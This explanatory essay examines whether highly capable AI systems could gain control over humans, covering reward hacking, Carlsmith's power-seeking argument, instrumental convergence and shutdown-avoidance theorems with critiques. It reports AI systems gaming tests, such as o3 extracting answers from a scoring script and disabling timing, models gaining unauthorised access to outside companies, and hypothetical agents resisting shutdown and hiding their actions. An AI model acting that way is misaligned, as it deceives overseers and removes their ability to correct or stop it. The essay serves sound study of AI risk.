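# Whether highly capable AI systems pursuing stated objectives could gain control over humans

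## The question, the basic terms and the argument in outline

Loss of control over AI means that people can no longer direct, correct or switch off AI systems they have built. Researchers have worried about this for nearly as long as computers have existed. Their argument starts from the ordinary engineering problem that a machine can meet the objective people gave it without doing what they wanted.

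METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes such a case. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. A scoring script would compare the program's output with a known correct answer and time the run. The program o3 wrote searched the script's running code for the correct answer, which the script had already worked out, and returned it without doing any calculation itself. It also disabled the step that makes the clock wait for the chip to finish, so the result appeared to be correct and almost infinitely fast. When METR then asked o3 ten times whether the plan fitted the user's intention, the model answered "no" each time.

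METR thought this kind of cheating fairly harmless in itself, because it is easy to spot and the code usually fails in obvious ways. Its frequency also varied widely. METR found it in 0.7% of runs across one large set of tasks, and in every run of one task from another set. Nobody lost control of anything. The question is what would happen if a far more capable system, with access to far more than a test script, pursued its objective in a similar way. Would it have reason to gather resources and resist correction? And could it do so well enough to take control from people? These questions are separate, because a system might tend to resist shutdown but lack the ability to succeed, or have the ability and never try.

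### How people train AI systems and put them to work

METR wanted fast code, but its script could check only whether the output matched and the measured time was short. In effect, that check became the stated objective, which is the goal, instruction or reward rule that people give a system. A stated objective may differ from what people want. Researchers use the term "misspecification" for cases where a system can fully meet the objective without doing what people wanted.

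Engineers train a modern AI system rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They build a network with billions of adjustable numbers, and an automatic procedure repeatedly changes those numbers until the network's outputs score well on some measure. The network with its final numbers is the trained model. Its makers choose the measure and the training material, but the procedure sets the numbers, and for the most part the makers cannot tell from the numbers what the model will do.

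Reinforcement learning is one way to train an AI system. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024), a review of the philosophical arguments about catastrophic risk, explains that the designer does not specify how to carry out the task. The system attempts it, a scoring rule gives the attempt a number (the reward), and the training procedure adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. After enough rounds, the system can become very good at whatever earns reward. In a well-known case from 2016, designers rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, reasonably assuming that points went with winning. The system learned to drive the boat in circles, collecting points without end.

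The reward is a tool for changing the model, not a payment that the model receives and enjoys. A model shaped by reward need not care about reward, and what it does pursue is a separate question. METR also points to a difference between the boat and o3. The boat system had no concept of a race, so ignorance could explain its behaviour. That explanation does not work for a model that can say, when asked, that its user wanted something else.

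Training a language model such as o3 begins with text prediction. The model processes an enormous amount of writing and predicts what comes next at each point, and every error leads to a small correction. Predicting well requires a lot of knowledge, including knowledge of what people tend to mean and want. Developers then train the model on examples of good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning, and apply reinforcement learning with rewards that come from human ratings or automatic checks. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes most such measures as proxies. For example, a user's rating stands in for a helpful conversation, and passing a test suite stands in for working code.

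OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a proxy produced behaviour nobody had intended. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, and OpenAI trained its models for that setting with a reward meant to encourage the style. The reward gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its mentions of goblins. The habit also grew in answers given without the Nerdy setting, and OpenAI probably strengthened it by using the models' own outputs as examples for fine-tuning. By the time OpenAI found the cause, it had already begun training its next model, GPT‑5.5, which had the habit too.

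The systems described so far produce only text. An agent is a system that chooses actions over many steps in ways that tend to bring about some goal. Developers turn a language model into an agent by wrapping it in a program that treats some of its output as commands, such as running code, opening a page or sending a message. The program carries out each command and feeds the result back as new text, and the model then produces another command, until the task is finished or someone stops it. Companies also apply reinforcement learning to these longer tasks. Since people cannot grade every attempt, they need automatic reward functions, as *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* notes, and o3 got around this sort of automatic check. METR's own tests gave o3 no reward, and METR takes the cheating as evidence of something the model had learned earlier, in training on similar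 tasks.

How much an AI agent can affect depends on its circumstances as well as its underlying model. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the evaluation group Apollo Research, distinguish a system's capabilities and propensities from its affordances (the tools and opportunities its environment offers) and its permissions (what its operators authorise it to do with them). A model without internet access starts from a much weaker position than the same model with a company's passwords.

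### Turing and Wiener

The mathematician Alan Turing raised this worry in a 1951 lecture. He said that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human powers, and that at some stage we should expect them to take control in the way described in Samuel Butler's Victorian novel *Erewhon*. He did not explain why they would.

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, came closer to describing a mechanism. Norbert Wiener, who had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, was writing about draughts programs that could beat their programmer after ten to twenty hours of play and instruction. He worried that although people may eventually be able to understand any machine, one that acts faster than they can follow could do damage before they understand it. He also worried that a machine that had learned to fight a nuclear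 war from war games might win on points even if the nation did not survive, if the game's rules for victory differed from what the country wanted. People still cite the article for its warning that those who use a machine they cannot interrupt need to make certain beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is what they actually want.

The machines Wiener describes mostly do harm because they act quickly and follow instructions literally. In one example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it. The factory does nothing to prevent him from stopping it. Wiener also suspected that a machine could not be both fully intelligent and fully obedient, and compared it to a clever Greek slave who ends up running his Roman master's affairs, but he did not develop the idea.

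### Carlsmith's six premises

The modern argument centres on the possibility that an AI system would resist human efforts to contain it. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gives the fullest version. Carlsmith writes that when a plane crashes or a reactor melts down, the damage is passive. Contamination is hard to clean up, but it is not trying to spread. A capable agent with the wrong objective might try to spread and gain power, because power helps with almost any objective (the thesis of instrumental convergence). Power here means the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. Carlsmith expects people to notice and contain other kinds of AI failure before they reach the largest scale, but sees much less reason to expect this when the system is working against the people containing it.

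The argument has six premises, all about the period up to 2070. Their labels come from the philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the argument, who restates it in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026).

1. Possibility: it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks which bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and their picture of the world is good enough to represent what gaining power over people would achieve.
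2. Incentives: there are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways, on any input they meet in use, than to build systems that would do so but still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Power-seeking: some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, because of problems with their objectives, and with large effects. Carlsmith suggests a collective total of more than a trillion dollars of damage.
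5. Disempowerment: some of this power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. Catastrophe: this loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith counts a system as planning if people can predict its behaviour by supposing that it uses a model of the world to choose actions that serve its objectives. The system need not maximise anything, have one simple goal or plan all the time. A chess program such as AlphaZero meets this standard, but a thermostat does not. A language model that writes a good business plan on request does not meet it either, unless it writes the plan to promote some objective of its own. Carlsmith admits that confusion about these concepts is one of the most likely ways for the argument to mislead.

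Two of the premises concern capability. Possibility is about what AI systems can do, and Disempowerment is about whether that is enough to overcome people who are trying to stop them. Alignment difficulty and Power-seeking concern motive, or propensity, which is what a system tends to do when it has a choice. The two categories overlap somewhat, since a system that meets the first premise already plans towards objectives of some kind. Incentives is a claim about companies and governments. In 2021 Carlsmith had to take seriously the possibility of an automated economy that ran largely on specialised tools with no plans of their own, and the premise looks much less speculative now that leading AI companies train language models as agents. Catastrophe is largely a value judgement, and Thorstad points out that some philosophers would reject it even if all the earlier premises were true.

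Each premise assumes the ones before it, so serious doubt about any premise weakens the conclusion, and evidence for one premise does not automatically support the next. The o3 case gives some support to Alignment difficulty, because it shows a developer releasing a useful model that behaves in ways users don't want. It is hardly evidence of power-seeking, because o3 gained only a score from the trick, and it has no bearing on whether anyone could disempower humanity.

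### Degrees of control

Official definitions of loss of control differ on how much has to go wrong. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes two of them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report requires that systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Losing control for an hour could meet the EU definition but would fall well short of the report's. A bill before the US Senate, which Stix and colleagues quote, counts any system that pursues goals other than those its designers intended.

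Loss of control can be divided into four degrees, from least to most serious. In the first, a system ignores an instruction, but someone notices and nothing further happens. The second is unauthorised access, in which a system gets into computers or accounts it has no permission to use, as OpenAI models did in July 2026 when they attacked outside companies, apparently to cheat on a test. People can still revoke the access and repair the damage. They no longer can in the third, where a system holds resources that people cannot recover, such as money they cannot trace or copies of itself on machines they cannot find, so switching off the original does not solve the problem. The fourth is general disempowerment, in which humanity may survive but can no longer decide important outcomes, including whether AI systems keep running.

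Stix and colleagues sort cases by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and by persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). They distinguish three categories: deviation; bounded loss of control, which people can contain at great cost; and strict loss of control, which is permanent. Persistence matters more for the present question because engineers can stop some very expensive accidents, but a system that has made itself impossible to correct leaves people with no way to prevent further harm, even if it does little damage at first.

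*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. On that definition, one party can lose control while another keeps it. When a company's AI agent breaks into another firm's servers, both companies have lost some control, but the state they operate in may have lost none. People could also lose control without any AI system gaining it, either through disruption alone or by handing over one decision after another until they can no longer follow what the machines are doing. Carlsmith's argument is about a different case, in which AI systems actively work against human oversight.

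Evidence is easiest to get for the lower degrees. An incident proves that something can happen outside a laboratory but seldom shows how often it will. A controlled experiment can isolate causes, but only in an artificial setting. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated 19 studies and gave none of them a high mark for how well its results carry over to real use. They add that a realistic test of the most dangerous abilities may be irresponsible to run. Conceptual arguments and theorems establish what follows for an idealised agent, and analysis of training helps researchers judge whether real systems come to resemble it. Measurements of progress provide evidence about capability but almost no evidence about motive. Nobody has observed general disempowerment, so researchers use scenario analysis to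 check whether a path to it is coherent, and expert forecasts to record how likely informed people think it is.

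## Why an agent with almost any goal might want power

Carlsmith's fourth premise is that some AI systems will seek power in ways nobody intended. The usual argument for this starts with the distinction between final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help achieve another goal. Someone saving for a house, for example, wants the money only as a means to buy it. Agents with very different final goals may need many of the same means, and an agent that needs enough of them could come into conflict with the people who built it.

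### From a chess robot to a general thesis

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave this argument its modern form in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain tendencies, which he called drives, unless their designers explicitly counteracted them. His main example in a conference talk, whose transcript he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), was a robot whose only purpose is to play chess. Without very careful design, he predicted, the robot would try to stop people unplugging it, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. It would do these things without being programmed to, because they would lead to more chess.

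Omohundro assumed that capable agents come to resemble expected utility maximisers, idealised agents that always pick the option with the highest probability-weighted value, because others can exploit an agent that falls short of this ideal. For example, a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will pay for one trip after another and end up back at the start with less money. A system that can rewrite its own code would have reason to find and remove such flaws. This pressure may be fairly weak, though. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), notes that an agent with inconsistent beliefs about probability loses little if it never meets a clever bookmaker.

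Bostrom developed the idea of drives into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that certain instrumental goals would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations. Many intelligent agents will therefore probably pursue them. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most adults file a tax return to avoid trouble that would interfere with much else they want, but nobody would call this a drive.

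His companion claim, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A system could surpass every human scientist and care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach. If so, people cannot count on a very intelligent machine to be wise or kind. They might still be able to predict some of its behavior because of instrumental convergence.

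*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a blog post from Utrecht University's Responsible Intelligent Systems project, disputes the chess robot example. It argues that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the set of moves it searches through, so more computing power would never lead it to consider being unplugged. This is right about programs such as AlphaZero, whose only possible actions are legal moves. It does not apply to an agent that can run any command on a computer, such as o3, which took its answer from METR's scoring script.

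### Survival, stable goals, resources and self-improvement

The best-known example about survival comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016). A robot told only to fetch coffee has a strong incentive to disable its off switch, even if it has no fear of death, because it can't fetch coffee once it is switched off. Omohundro (2016) makes the same point about chess in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*.

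This reasoning applies only if the agent's goal lies in the future and the agent expects its own continued existence to help achieve it. A robot whose only goal is to deliver coffee has no reason to survive after delivering it. Bostrom adds that software that can copy itself may have little reason to preserve any particular copy, as long as something continues to pursue the goal.

An agent may also accept shutdown if it is unsure what its objective is. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, describes a robot that aims to give a person what she wants but does not know exactly what that is. If she reaches for the off switch, the robot learns that its plan was probably bad, so letting her switch it off serves its goal. This incentive shrinks as the robot becomes more certain of its objective. It can also disappear if the person is a poor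 judge, which is why a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

An agent also has reason to keep its final goal as it is. In one of Omohundro's examples, an agent that loves books has reason to stop an arsonist from changing its goal to burning them. The same reasoning makes an AI system difficult to correct, because correcting it may mean changing its goal. Bostrom points out exceptions. An agent might adopt the goal of keeping its promises, and let others verify this, so that they will trust it in a deal. It might also delete part of a goal that takes up a lot of memory and will probably never matter.

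Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. On their view, an agent that drops a goal is not failing to take the means to it, because it no longer has that goal. They may be right, but an agent could still preserve its goals without being rationally required to. An agent that chooses actions by their expected effect on the number of books will avoid being changed into one that burns them, because it still has the old goal when it chooses.

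Resources are more obviously useful. Omohundro lists space, time, matter and free energy, and almost every project uses some of each. Bostrom argues that an agent with very advanced technology and no serious rivals could use material from elsewhere even if it cared only about one small region of space. It could build defences around that region, or computers to plan for it. For a weaker agent, acquiring more resources may use up more than it brings in, and buying them legally may be more efficient than stealing them.

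Self-improvement seems very useful to an agent, since a better algorithm helps with everything it does afterwards. Omohundro thought it would be hopeless to forbid, because an intelligent system would treat barriers around its code as one more problem to solve, perhaps by building a second system to make the changes it could not make itself. But intelligence also takes resources. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

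Self-improvement can also conflict with keeping one's goals. Bales and colleagues report an argument by Salib that an AI system might see self-improvement as a risk because it might be unable to control the goals of its improved successor. The system would face much the same problem as the people who build it.

### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad grants that power would be useful to many agents and asks what follows from that. He separates three claims that are easy to run together:

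- Goal Realization: there are things, such as power, that would increase the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power.

The argument for catastrophe needs the last of these, and evidence for Goal Realization is not enough to establish it. Thorstad uses himself as an example. Money would help with many of his goals, and he pursues it to the extent of wanting his monthly salary. But he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, so neither fear of prison nor lack of ability explains his restraint. He also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law, and he is not willing to sacrifice these for money. Few people would rob a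 bank, and almost nobody seeks permanent control over humanity. Most would find it unappealing even if they expected to succeed.

So the usefulness of money determines only what the robber could gain. His decision also depends on what he would lose by his own standards, which the instrumental convergence thesis doesn't cover. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) applies a similar criticism to survival, pointing out that anyone who wants to predict that agents will resist shutdown needs to specify how they balance conflicting goals.

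### Where scruples come from

Defenders of the argument can reply that the bank example works only because of Thorstad's values. Someone just as intelligent who cared only about money would rob the bank. Scruples are values, and if the orthogonality thesis is right, an agent does not gain them by becoming more capable. Good behaviour would not prove that an agent has scruples. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants only to calculate digits of pi and cooperates with people because that is the best way to do it. It would destroy them as soon as it expected to get more digits that way.

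Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend the strongest version of this reply in *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect that a superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than any human, would care about many strange things if developers built it with current methods, none of which would be best served by keeping people alive, happy and free. Even if it didn't hate anyone, people would be in its way because they could switch it off and might build a rival superintelligence with which it would have to share resources. The possibility of a rival would give it reason to act early, and it would hide its actions until nobody could interfere. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a superintelligence could care deeply about people, but they think researchers currently have great difficulty predicting or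 shaping what such a system would want.

The orthogonality thesis does not by itself show that an AI system would seek power. Bostrom says in a footnote that his thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible. A superintelligence that wants only paperclips is possible, and so is a kind one. Bales and colleagues describe an objection by Müller and Cannon, who think that an AI system would threaten humanity only if it could reflect on its own goals, and that a system with this ability might not keep an arbitrary goal. Bales and colleagues reply that some people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without reflecting on their goals in this way.

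Thorstad argues that the danger depends on how far an AI system's goals depart from what people intended. He finds it unsurprising that AI systems might have some unintended goals, but a system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is no danger. A dangerous system would have to give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or value something else so highly that it outweighed the harm. He doubts that language models are heading that way, because they understand moral reasons well. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model answered that it would not, because its goal would be to save lives and end suffering.

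This is good evidence that GPT-4o understood the objection, but weaker evidence about how a model would act, since o3 cheated even though it could state that its user wanted something else. Whether a system acquires scruples or only learns about them depends on how training works, and no thesis about which minds are possible can settle that.

### How much power a goal requires

Even an agent with no scruples might want only a moderate amount of power. Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, examines the claim that acquiring extreme amounts of resources would promote almost any goal. On one natural reading, an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely than some baseline. Sharadin tries several general baselines, such as the chance of success if the agent does nothing, and finds counterexamples to each. He concludes that the action has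 to be compared with a specific alternative.

Whether extreme resources would help with almost any goal depends on what they are compared with. Acquiring them would help more than having none, but this is alarming only if an agent has no option in between. The much more alarming claim, that acquiring extreme rather than moderate resources would help with almost any goal, is false. Someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million, and someone who wants to be middle class would fail by becoming too rich.

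Bostrom considered the modest goal of making 32 paperclips. An expected utility maximiser could never be completely certain that it had made 32 good ones. It could therefore keep acquiring resources to check, as long as no other action had a higher expected value. That condition matters because if the agent is already 99.9% sure, more checking can raise its probability of success by at most a tenth of a percentage point, so even a slight preference for leaving other people's property alone could stop it.

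Open-ended goals are harder for Sharadin to deal with, because an agent calculating digits of pi would always benefit from another computer. He replies that nobody has shown most goals to be open-ended. He also argues that, even if having vast resources would help an agent with such a goal, trying to get them is difficult and can go disastrously wrong, so the agent might do better by seeking less.

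In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but thinks it may predict little in general, because we can't always rank an agent's options by how much power they offer without knowing its final goals. The claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, so how much weight to give it depends partly on how capable AI systems become.

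Sharadin's criticism is strongest against the claim that nearly every goal would make a capable agent dangerous. Carlsmith's premise is narrower. It concerns only some deployed systems, and a few with open-ended goals might be enough to make it true. The many strange preferences that Yudkowsky and Soares expect would make such a goal more likely, since only one of them has to be impossible to satisfy. But having many preferences also makes an agent more likely to care about something that would hold it back, as Thorstad's other values keep him from robbing a bank.

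### Services instead of agents

Advanced AI might not consist of agents. In a 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed that it could instead consist of services, each doing a bounded job such as translating a document or designing a part. Bales and colleagues summarise him as holding that advanced systems without goals, in the relevant sense, are both possible and desirable. A service that has finished its translation has nothing to gain from staying switched on or acquiring more computers, so the argument for power-seeking would not apply to it.

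The main reply is that customers will pay for a system that can take on a whole project and deal with problems as they come up, and that they would rather not approve every step. Bales and colleagues cite Carlsmith's argument that systems with goals are well suited to complex tasks in the real world, which gives developers a reason to build them. Systems might also come to pursue goals when developers train them on such tasks, even if nobody designed them to. Auto-GPT, an early attempt to build a goal-pursuing system on purpose, gave ChatGPT internet access and other tools. Drexler may still be right about what is technically possible, but a world of services alone looks unlikely now that leading companies train agents. Most agents, however, still work on tasks that have an end.

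### Possible goals and actual ones

Even supporters of the informal argument have wanted something firmer. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, call it intuitively compelling but "primarily philosophical", and they and others have tried to prove versions of it. Bales and colleagues credit Ben Goertzel with the objection that a proof about most possible goals would still leave a gap. Safety depends on which goals future systems actually develop, and human intentions, training material and technical limits will all constrain these.

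A sufficiently capable agent that wants something without limit, and gives people no weight, would have reason to take power from them and to stop them correcting it. This conceptual argument gives a reason for concern, but it does not establish how often training produces such agents or how far one would go. How far it would go depends on what else it wants and what it would have to give up in the attempt.

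## What theorems about optimal agents prove

The claim that power helps with most goals has no exact meaning until someone specifies which goals count and how to measure power. Several researchers have done this in mathematical models and proved versions of the claim. Critics accept the proofs but question how far the results apply to AI systems that people might build.

### Measuring power

Most of these theorems use a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. It consists of a set of states, the actions an agent can take in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to every state, and the agent receives that number at each step it spends there. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by a discount rate γ, between 0 and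 1, so an agent with γ close to 1 values later rewards almost as much as immediate ones. A policy specifies what the agent does in each state, and it is optimal if no other policy collects more discounted reward.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) examines what optimal policies have in common when the reward function varies but the states and actions stay fixed.

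Suppose a robot stands at a junction with four doors. One leads to permanent shutdown, and each of the other three leads to a room where the robot can stay as long as it likes. The rewards of these four states are independent draws from the same distribution, and the robot is so patient that what it collects on the way hardly matters. It will therefore go wherever the reward is highest. Each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so staying on is best for 3/4 of reward assignments.

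This counts the goals that favour staying on. Turner and colleagues measure power separately, with a formula for the power of a state s:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over reward functions R of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the total discounted reward that the best policy for R would collect, starting from s. It is high if an agent in that state could do well by the standards of R. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s now, which the agent can no longer change. Averaging over many reward functions makes the formula measure the ability to achieve a range of goals, not just one. The fraction in front converts the total to a reward per step. An agent that receives a reward r at every step from the next one onwards collects a discounted total of γr/(1 − γ), and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ gives r again. Without the fraction, the totals would grow without limit as γ approached 1.

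Power in this sense is roughly the reward per step that an agent would average if it were given a random goal and pursued it perfectly. If each state's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a switched-off state has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw, because the agent has no choices. If the agent can stay in its current room or move to a second room and stay there, the first room has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. If the agent can visit the second room but must leave again at once, the first room's power is 7/12 for a patient agent.

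Assuming that agents pursue their objectives perfectly can give odd results. Somebody buying a lottery ticket could choose the winning one, so by this measure they have the power to win the lottery. For such cases, Turner and colleagues suggest measuring power by the policies an agent knows how to find.

### More options, more power

The two main results compare the futures open to an agent. They describe each future by how often the agent visits each state, with later visits counting for less. One state offers at least as many options as another if its futures include a copy of all the other state's futures, perhaps with the states relabelled.

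If one state's possible futures include a copy of another's, the first state has at least as much power for most reward functions. A similar result applies when an agent chooses between two actions that lead into separate regions, which it can't reach in any other way. If one region's futures include a copy of the other's, entering the larger region is optimal at least as often as entering the smaller one, so keeping options open tends to be optimal.

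"Most" has a technical meaning here. The numbers in any reward function can be reassigned to the states in different ways. Of all the arrangements that favour one side or the other, at least half favour the side with more options. In the robot case, four different numbers can be arranged in 24 ways. Six put the highest number on the switched-off state, and the other 18 put it on a room.

The proof works by swapping rewards. If switching off is best, exchanging its reward with that of any of the three rooms makes that room best instead. Each arrangement that favours switching off can therefore be turned into three that favour staying on, whatever the four rewards are.

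Turner and colleagues prove a result that covers many more environments, for agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. Such agents tend not to end up in any particular state if they could stay in others instead. Shutdown is a terminal state, which an agent cannot leave, so in many environments these agents tend to avoid it. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a player who runs into a ghost ends on a single "game over" screen, whereas one who survives can still reach thousands of other outcomes. Avoiding the ghost is therefore optimal under most reward functions, even though most have nothing to do with the game's usual score.

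This isn't true by definition, because the route with more power is sometimes a detour. Suppose an agent can go to a junction that leads to three end states, or to another that leads to only two of them. If rewards are evenly spread, the larger junction has a power of 3/4 and the smaller one 2/3. But two times out of three, the agent can reach the best end state through the smaller junction, and going to the larger one first would only delay the agent.

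The agents in the model have no instincts and avoid shutdown only because other states are worth more to them. The theorems are therefore a good answer to researchers who had suggested that fears of power-seeking came from projecting human instincts onto machines. But Turner and colleagues do not claim to have proved that superintelligent systems will seek power, since trained systems rarely find optimal policies and most real tasks hide part of the state from the agent. They conjecture, but do not prove, that very patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. That result would matter much more for Carlsmith's argument than the theorems do.

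### What the count leaves out

Thorstad accepts the mathematics but disputes what follows from it. The count in the robot example is the same whatever the three rooms are. The theorem applies equally to an agent that avoids shutdown to save whales and one that avoids it to rule the world. In Thorstad's view, shutdown avoidance belongs to a later stage of the argument for catastrophe. It is a reason to doubt that people could simply switch off a system that was trying to take over, but not a reason to think that a system would try.

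He is right that avoiding shutdown is not the same as seeking domination. Resisting shutdown would still be a serious failure, but the model covers it only in part, because the robot avoids shutdown by choosing a different door, which has no downside. A real system might have to deceive its operators or disable a safeguard, and the theorems do not establish for how many goals that would be worthwhile.

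An earlier theorem by Benson-Tilsen and Soares deals with resources directly. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, explains that their model divides the universe into regions. At each step, the agent distributes resources among the regions and acts in each one to maximize total value across them. Roughly, such an agent does not mind draining a region it is indifferent to, and it prefers to drain any region whose resources would produce more value elsewhere.

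The result is alarming if people live in a region to which the agent is indifferent, but that indifference is an assumption of the model. Thorstad thinks such a theorem adds little to familiar discussions of how an agent should trade off values against each other.

In his next objection, Thorstad supposes that the shutdown door leads to Dreamland, a large network of states that the robot can move between but never leave. In all of them it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 100 states and the three rooms stay as they were, the best of the 103 states is in Dreamland for 100/103 of reward assignments. The reasoning that predicted that the robot would avoid shutdown now predicts that it will almost always go through the shutdown door.

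If such counts are a good guide to behaviour, developers can easily solve the problem by teaching AI systems about Dreamland. One reply is that a sophisticated agent might realise that 100 ways of counting sheep are much the same and value them all alike. Thorstad has some sympathy for this reply, but the original count also treated every state as a separate chance of a high reward. Someone could change the fraction for the robot just by dividing each room into four corners.

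It is plausible that real goals are mostly about things outside Dreamland, such as working code or money in an account, and that an agent with such goals would not be drawn to Dreamland. But this defense depends on what AI systems actually come to want, and the theorem includes no assumptions about that.

The most serious objection is that rearrangements of an agent's rewards matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them. Suppose a robot values being switched off at 3 and the three rooms at 2, 1 and 0. Most rearrangements of these values would make it stay on, but it will switch itself off because it acts on the values it has.

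Thorstad illustrates this with his own values. He could help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or he could rob her (−100), blackmail her (−150) or murder her (−500). This has the same structure as the robot case, and 3/4 of the rearrangements of these values would make him a criminal. But his upbringing and capacity to learn made some values far more likely than others, so it isn't just luck that he is not a criminal. Similarly, AI developers choose their training material and rewards with some care, though imperfectly.

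At most, the count shows what to expect if developers use no judgement, and Thorstad argues that it therefore does not answer the question people care about. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. That may be true, but the theorems do not establish how hard it is.

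### From optimal agents to trained ones

Turner has since become more critical of the early work than many of its opponents. In a May 2023 note at the top of the blog post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, he calls the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He objects that it gives a very unrealistic picture of what reward does in training. The theory treats the reward function as the agent's goal, but a trained system may have a different goal or none.

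The note recommends later work that drops the assumption of optimal behaviour. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) covers any procedure that turns an adjustable input, such as a reward function, into a choice. The procedure might be a whole training run. A procedure is retargetable if, whenever an input leads it to choose an outcome from a small set, some rearrangement of that input would make it choose from a larger set instead. If there are always n different rearrangements that do this, at least n times as many inputs lead to the larger set as to the smaller one.

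For example, suppose a game of Pac-Man can end in only three ways: dying at once, reaching a cherry or reaching an apple. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways. Dying is best in two of them and surviving is best in four. The theorem gives the same ratio for any procedure with two such rearrangements of the values, whether or not it finds the best outcome. The theorem does not apply to a procedure that always chooses death, because that procedure is not retargetable.

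A procedure that chooses among the three outcomes at random also counts as retargetable, because it is always more likely to survive than to die. It has no goal, so "tends to seek power" here describes the kind of outcome most inputs lead to and cannot describe a motive.

Turner and Tadepalli argue that better training methods will be more retargetable. Their main example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which rewards are rare. DQN, an early deep-learning method, could not train an agent to leave the first room, so no change to the rewards could make it leave. Go-Explore, a later method, explores well enough to find distant rewards, so moving the reward can change where its agent goes. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that AI systems will eventually be able to resist deactivation, and that most reward functions would then train them to seek power.

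Developers cannot easily avoid retargetability, because a method that can train a system for many tasks is more useful than one that can't. But the same flexibility might let them train a system to accept shutdown. The theorem is based on the number of possible inputs, not on which ones developers would choose, so Thorstad's objection about rearranged values still applies. Turner and Tadepalli also accept that their results are no cause for concern if a system shares human interests.

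Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, add training to the model. They start from the set of goals for which the agent's behaviour in training would be optimal. Several goals can fit the same behaviour, as in the simple game CoinRun. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so the agent's behaviour fit both the goal of reaching the coin and that of reaching the end. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

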